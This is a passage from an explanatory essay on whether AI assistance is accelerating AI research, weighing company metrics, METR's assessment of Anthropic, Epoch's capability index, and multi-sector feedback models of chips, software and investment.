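Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the missing elasticity, using company accounts instead of opinions. A more capable model can do the work of several copies of a weaker one. They infer that one index point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute, based on a 2023 study of how far extra computing power at run time can replace training. They also assume that a company divides its budget efficiently, so that a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises research effort by 1 per cent times AI labour's share of research spending. The missing elasticity is then between 0.15 and 0.3 times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers.

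To pass this version of the test with the higher value, a company would have to spend more than half of its research budget on running AI systems. With the lower value, even the entire budget would not quite be enough. But the 2023 study is out of date, and it may undervalue models that can do things no number of copies of a weaker model could do.

No company has published the share. OpenAI came closest in July 2026, when it launched GPT-5.6 and reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it started at 1 per cent at most. It could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.3 to 30 per cent, and these would have very different implications for the test. The figure also leaves out wages, because it covers only compute.

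Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become dramatically more valuable in research. That is a fair inference, since OpenAI could have used the chips to run experiments instead. The increase shows that OpenAI expects a good return from its agents, but not how much faster the company's algorithms are improving as a result.

### More output and faster research

The claim that AI is accelerating AI research can mean that engineers produce more code, that a company reaches a given research result sooner, or that its models gain capability at a higher rate. For the acceleration to sustain itself, that rate would also have to keep rising without more staff or chips. Each of these can happen without the next, and the companies' most striking numbers are about code output.

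Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Review now causes delays, since people struggle to check all the extra code. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain, which is the same idea as Jones and Tonetti's weak links.

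OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's research staff use agents. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was lower than the staff's working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure input, so an agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds as much to them as one that spends all night finding a better algorithm.

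OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026. This measure is closer to research, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these metrics, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

The evidence is better on whether AI can do particular kinds of research. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The best agent that METR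 tested sped up the heavily optimised NanoGPT program by only about 1.5 per cent.

Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked the models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. This sample favours the models, because the researcher had made a poor choice in every case. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is good evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that it is better than a researcher's.

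In another test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the measured performance gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

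People still supply much of the direction in daily work. Researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text the agents produce. An index that Anthropic published in September rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026) and none of the work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026). Anthropic put the share that Claude led at under 1 per cent in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings.

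The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects without speeding up the rest, or lead none and still make every researcher twice as fast.

Anthropic's evidence does not establish its claim of "compounding acceleration". The company argues that a conservative reading implies this even if Claude never develops good research judgement, because each person can direct far more work. But if each researcher can direct ten times as much work, research may speed up once and then stay at that speed. To compound, the resulting improvements have to raise research effort again by enough to offset the harder problems. The three-elasticity test examines this condition, but Anthropic's figures do not measure it.

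### The steady rise of Epoch's index

If AI were already speeding up progress strongly, the models' scores should be rising faster and faster. But on Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the best score on its index had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

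A straight line on this index still means rapid progress, because each point corresponds to a constant percentage increase in computing power or efficiency, but it doesn't mean that progress is accelerating. During 2026, code output and agent use multiplied while the frontier stayed on roughly the same line. A sceptic can reasonably infer that a shortage of chips for experiments or of human attention held up most of the extra activity, or that most of it went into keeping pace with harder problems.

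AI progress clearly accelerated earlier, but AI research assistants probably did little to cause it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examines, and attributes it to reasoning models. The first reasoning models appeared when Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. A new training method can therefore speed up progress without any feedback loop, so it is risky to credit later jumps to AI research assistants. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

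The main reply is that the effects take time to appear. Researchers have to turn an idea into working code, test it, include it in a large training run and evaluate the finished model before the public sees a score. At OpenAI, agents overtook people in hours worked only in June 2026, so models released by September can contain little of the agents' work. This reply becomes weaker with time, because models released during 2027 should score clearly above the old line if the agents matter as much as their running time suggests.

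The latest public score doesn't settle this. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's index, shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. Epoch fixes GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so the increase is 24 points in fifteen months, or about 19 a year. That is faster than 14 a year, but the rate is unreliable because it is based on only two models, and each score is uncertain by a few points. Epoch also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so the two rates come from slightly different scales.

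### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR dealt with the delay by including unreleased Anthropic models in its assessment. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR allows for further sources of error and considers anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible.

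The internal models affect this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. He cites lower estimates from two of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it issues with new models), which give at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for a Haiku model. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer models.

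Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A company can improve faster than its rivals for reasons specific to it, such as adopting methods they already use, so 1.4 may be a better guide to the whole field.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, AI now affects both the amount of code and the rate of capability growth. The companies' own figures had not established the second effect.

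To double the rate of capability growth, the rate of algorithmic progress would have to more than double. With the values from Cunningham and colleagues, a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index, and a yearly quadrupling of training compute adds about 9. If compute keeps growing at the same rate and the total doubles from 16 points a year to 32, efficiency has to supply about 23 points instead of 7, which means growing more than three times as fast. These values describe the industry in general and may not fit Anthropic.

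It still does not establish a ratio above one, because METR observed a growing company, not one with fixed staff and chips. AI can contribute more because the models have improved or because the company spends more on running them. Only improvements in the models belong to a loop driven by software alone, and at OpenAI, at least, spending on running models grew enormously in 2026. The doubling could also be a temporary speed-up, since one year of faster progress looks much the same whether or not it lasts.

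METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. This would be evidence that the speed-up will not end soon, but METR says it has little confidence in the finding because it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the project. Outsiders cannot check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

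Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other work. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in the near term is more likely in narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, than in the broad ones that matter to the economy. A narrow acceleration could still sustain the feedback loop if those capabilities were enough to keep improving the algorithms.

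Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He added that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. That threshold concerns how much AI has raised the pace of progress, so a company could cross it with a ratio well below one.

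### What the companies could publish

The test needs three numbers, and outsiders lack good data on all three. For r, Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to disclose the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is growing now. They also ask how research spending is split between staff, data, experimental compute and inference. These shares are the weights used to calculate the growth of research effort from the growth of each input, and the unknown share for inference could change r considerably. Suppose efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple in a year, while the inference compute used for research grows 100-fold. Then r is 0.97 if inference accounts for 1 per cent of spending, 0.76 if it accounts for 10 per cent, and 0.51 if it accounts for 30 per cent. These values would be too low if the new agents' work had not yet improved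 efficiency, so a company would have to publish the figures over several years.

Total research spending would provide a check on current estimates if each company also published an index of the prices it pays. Outsiders cannot easily construct one because computing power gets cheaper every year while wages do not. Separate counts of researchers, engineers and other employees would also help, since most estimates now use total headcount.

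The most useful evidence on how research effort responds to capability would be a randomised trial in which some teams work with a newer model and others with an older one. Such a trial could distinguish a response at the 15 per cent threshold from one of 9 per cent. If the two models were five points apart on the index, research effort would be about 2.2 times as high with the newer one in the first case, and about 1.5 times as high in the second. The trial would have to measure finished research, such as verified gains in training efficiency, rather than the amount of code or the participants' own estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know what share of technical advances AI systems produce and how well they do on real training problems when they work alone.

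To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, companies could measure their algorithmic gains at several scales of training. This would test the assumption behind the value of 6.5, which is that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute does.

OpenAI says governments should require companies to track and publish their progress towards self-improving AI. Anthropic plans to release its own analysis of how fast its models are improving. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that details of what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but it applies much less to the share of a research budget spent on inference, from which a competitor would learn little about how to build a better model.

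## Could chips and investment sustain the acceleration if software alone could not?

AI companies buy more chips every year, and each new generation of chips is better than the last. A returns ratio below one for software implies only that the acceleration would fade if both trends stopped. While they continue, two wider feedback loops could make up for weak returns in software. In the hardware loop, AI systems improve the design and manufacture of chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, AI raises a company's revenue or a country's income, and the extra money pays for more chips, data and research.

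Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments, but the order makes sense. Chip density has a ratio of about five, far above any estimate for software, and building another copy of a factory doesn't get harder in the way that making another discovery does.

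The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion for the economy as a whole. If machines did all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not cause it on its own. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast production could grow using US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It estimates that a fully automated economy that concentrated on reproducing its own equipment could double in about a year with no new technology, even after allowing for construction delays and resource depletion.

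An economy that doubled every year would be growing very fast, but its growth would not be accelerating. It would be exactly at the threshold where steady technical progress is enough to make growth accelerate. Today's economy is far from that threshold because people work at every stage of production. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* measures the remaining distance by the share of each dollar spent on a good that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the whole supply chain.

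### Sectors that speed each other up

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the Jones approach to a network of research sectors. Each sector has its own diminishing returns, but research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and higher output finances more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs the diminishing returns.

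The condition uses a table with a row and a column for every quantity that accumulates, such as software efficiency or chip performance. Each cell gives the percentage change in the amount added to one quantity each year (dA/dt in the Jones equation) when another rises by 1 per cent. If a 1 per cent gain raises that yearly amount by more than 1 per cent, the proportional growth rate goes up.

A hypothetical example with two sectors, software and chip research, shows how this works. For software, λ is 1 and β is 1.2, which gives the Stockfish ratio of 0.83. For chip research, β is 0.2, the value for chip density. People still do nearly all chip research, so 1 per cent more AI labour adds only 0.05 per cent to it. The number of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. AI labour rises in proportion to both software efficiency and chip performance, since improving either lets the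 same number of chips run more AI researchers.

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software improvement | +0.80% | +1.00% |
| Pace of chip improvement | +0.05% | +0.85% |

Neither software nor chips can sustain an acceleration alone. With chips frozen, a 1 per cent gain in software raises the pace of software improvement by only 0.8 per cent, so growth slows. The equivalent figure for chips, with software frozen, is 0.85 per cent, so growth slows there too.

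Now suppose software improves by 4 per cent and chips by 1 per cent. The pace of software improvement rises by 4 × 0.80 + 1 × 1.00, or 4.2 per cent. The pace of chip improvement rises by 4 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.85, or 1.05 per cent. Each increase is 1.05 times the corresponding gain, so both growth rates go up.

That factor of 1.05 is the table's dominant eigenvalue, the largest factor by which the table can multiply a set of gains while leaving their proportions unchanged (here, four to one). Davidson and colleagues show that growth accelerates when the dominant eigenvalue exceeds one.

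Even a weak link from AI to chip research can sustain the acceleration, because the other links in the loop are strong. AI labour rises in full proportion to chip improvements, and returns to chip research diminish very slowly. In this example, the eigenvalue exceeds one if a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises chip research by more than about 0.033 per cent.

Acceleration can be very slow if the eigenvalue is only slightly above one. The next table shows how long software's doubling time would take to fall from twelve months to six, once the ratio between the two sectors' growth rates has become constant.

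| Gain in chip research from 1% more AI labour | Dominant eigenvalue | Time for software's doubling time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | Never |
| 0.05% | 1.05 | about 40 years |
| 0.10% | 1.17 | about 10 years |
| 0.20% | 1.36 | 3.6 years |

The same reasoning applies to companies that learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that shared improvements can make the research ecosystem self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A ratio below one at Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore not show that the ratio for the whole industry is below one.

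### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and the other sectors only 5 per cent automated, the model reached a singularity, meaning infinite growth in finite time, within six years. This is best read as extremely fast growth within those years, not literal infinity, as Ord's caution about such points implies.

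Six years is much shorter than the forty years in the two-sector example, which has a similarly small share of automation but leaves out the economic loop. The starting speed also matters. If full automation had already cut software's doubling time to one month, the example would reach infinity in about seven years instead of more than eighty. But to keep up, chips would have to improve about sixfold a year from the start, and no chip industry has come close to that.

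The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that software research is fully automated, which removes the limit set by human tasks in the fastest-moving sector and produces the initial burst of speed. The calibration also applies returns measured over a few years of AI progress to a far larger range of improvement, where returns may be lower.

Bottlenecks could weaken the links between sectors, but Davidson and colleagues find that they do not overturn the result as long as AI automates tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding when tasks are complements. Suppose AI does a fixed 5 per cent of the tasks in chip research, with Tadepalli's σ of 0.61. Unlimited AI labour would raise chip research by 14 per cent at most. If σ were one, a thousandfold increase in AI labour would raise it by 41 per cent, and further increases would keep adding to it. With complementary tasks, 5 per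 cent automation can start the loop, but AI has to keep taking over new tasks to sustain it.

AI could probably automate some sectors faster than others. Chip design is done on computers and may resemble AI research, where Tadepalli's figures imply rapid automation. Running a chip factory or building a power station is probably more like the rest of the economy, where machines have taken over tasks much more slowly.

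### How much income each gain has to bring

Cunningham and colleagues apply the eigenvalue condition to AI development itself. Their three-elasticity test then gains two terms for the money that better AI brings in. In the notation used so far, the condition is:

$$r\,\varepsilon_{E,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} \;+\; \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}) \;+\; r\,w\,\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C} \;>\; 1$$

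- Y is income, which can stand for national output or for one company's revenue, and ε with the subscript Y,C is its percentage rise when capability rises by 1 per cent.
- The subscripts C,T and C,D mark the response of capability to training compute and to data.
- w is the share of research effort that comes from computing power, for experiments and for running AI researchers.

The first term is the software loop. The second covers income spent on training compute and data, and the third covers spending on research compute. The formula assumes that the stocks of compute and data eventually grow in proportion to income.

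Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating this condition to future work, but the values from their simpler test allow a rough calculation. The software term was 0.56, the elasticity of capability to training compute was 6.5, and r was one. If computing power makes up two-thirds of research effort and data add nothing, the two economic terms come to about 10.8 times the response of income. These terms have to contribute the remaining 0.44 to bring the total to one, so each point on Epoch's index has to raise income by about 4 per cent. With the more cautious software term of 0.19, the required increase is about 7.5 per cent.

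A company could spend the income from each training run on a larger one. Even with no algorithmic progress, this could sustain an acceleration if each point of capability raised income by more than 15 per cent.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The index has risen 14 points a year, so revenue has grown about 8 per cent per point, enough to pass both versions of the test. But this figure overstates the effect of capability, because some of the growth came from customers discovering products that already existed. The index has risen in a nearly straight line, which suggests that the true response of revenue to capability is smaller or that its effects have yet to appear.

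National output appears to respond very little to AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. If the index gained 42 points in that time, each point would add about 0.02 per cent, roughly two hundred times too little. The executives may be badly wrong, especially if AI starts to take over whole jobs, but at present the economic loop is far stronger for an AI company than for the wider economy that has to pay for AI.

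### Running out of GDP

An AI company can grow much faster than the economy only by taking a larger share of it. The economist Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the six-year simulation, calls this problem running out of GDP, because productivity may not rise fast enough to sustain growth in AI investment. A budget that started at 1 per cent of GDP and tripled every year would equal all of GDP in a little over four years. Spending growth would have to slow long before then, unless AI had made the economy grow much faster.

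This affects the loop's eventual strength as well as its speed. As the AI industry's share of the economy approaches a limit, the percentage by which each point of capability raises the industry's income has to fall towards the percentage by which it raises GDP. On the figures above, it would fall from 8 per cent towards 0.02 per cent. The loop would then be too weak to sustain the acceleration until AI raised productivity across the economy.

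Outside finance partly hides this problem. Cunningham and colleagues note that most of the companies' spending is funded by investors who expect future revenue, rather than from current revenue. That speeds up the loop, because a company can buy chips years before its products earn the money, but it also means spending could collapse if the revenue doesn't follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It warns that if such investments fail to earn revenue, companies may cut them sharply, and the fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow substantially. Progress would then depend more on algorithms, so the software ratio would again matter more.

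Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much time such a slowdown could cost. They treat experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. With Y now standing for METR's time horizon, and training and experimental compute growing together, the growth rates obey:

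$$g_Y = \varepsilon_{Y,T}\,(1+r)\,g_{\text{compute}}$$

More compute allows larger training runs and more of the experiments that improve algorithms. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, a model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than the earlier trend implied. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must happen after spending growth slows.

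The forecast extrapolates from a seven-month doubling time for horizons, but METR's figures since 2023 show much faster growth, so AI may pass some of these milestones before spending slows at all. In two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the horizon rose with training compute at a fairly constant rate across about four orders of magnitude. This supports the forecast's link between compute and horizons, but it doesn't test the assumption that AI labour cannot replace experiments, on which the whole forecast depends.

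### Factories, power and local opposition

Physical delays mostly affect the speed of the wider economic loops. A company can put a new chip design into an existing factory fairly quickly, but new factories and power plants take years to build, and other firms take time to adopt AI and raise their output. Cunningham and colleagues expect these loops to be slower for this reason, and leave them out of their main calibration.

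Like a minimum generation time, a fixed delay slows the loop without changing the eigenvalue. But if one round, from better AI to a working factory full of new equipment, takes three years, only two rounds fit in a six-year forecast. Most of the acceleration in that period would have to come from software and from whatever existing factories can produce.

Automation could shorten some of these delays, and the one-year doubling time in *The AI Industrial Explosion* already accounts for construction time. But that estimate assumes machines do all physical and mental work, far more than the 5 per cent automation in the simulation.

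Political opposition is harder to classify, because it can delay a project or stop it. In the United States, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, which is substantial even for an industry investing hundreds of billions of dollars. But developers may build some of the capacity elsewhere, in which case the opposition would delay the loop without permanently weakening it.

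A lasting national limit would have a different effect, depending on what it capped. If it capped only the number of data centres, better chips could still raise the computing power inside them, as in the two-sector example, where the number of chips never changes. If it capped total computing power, the hardware and economic loops could no longer add any, and software alone would have to sustain the acceleration.
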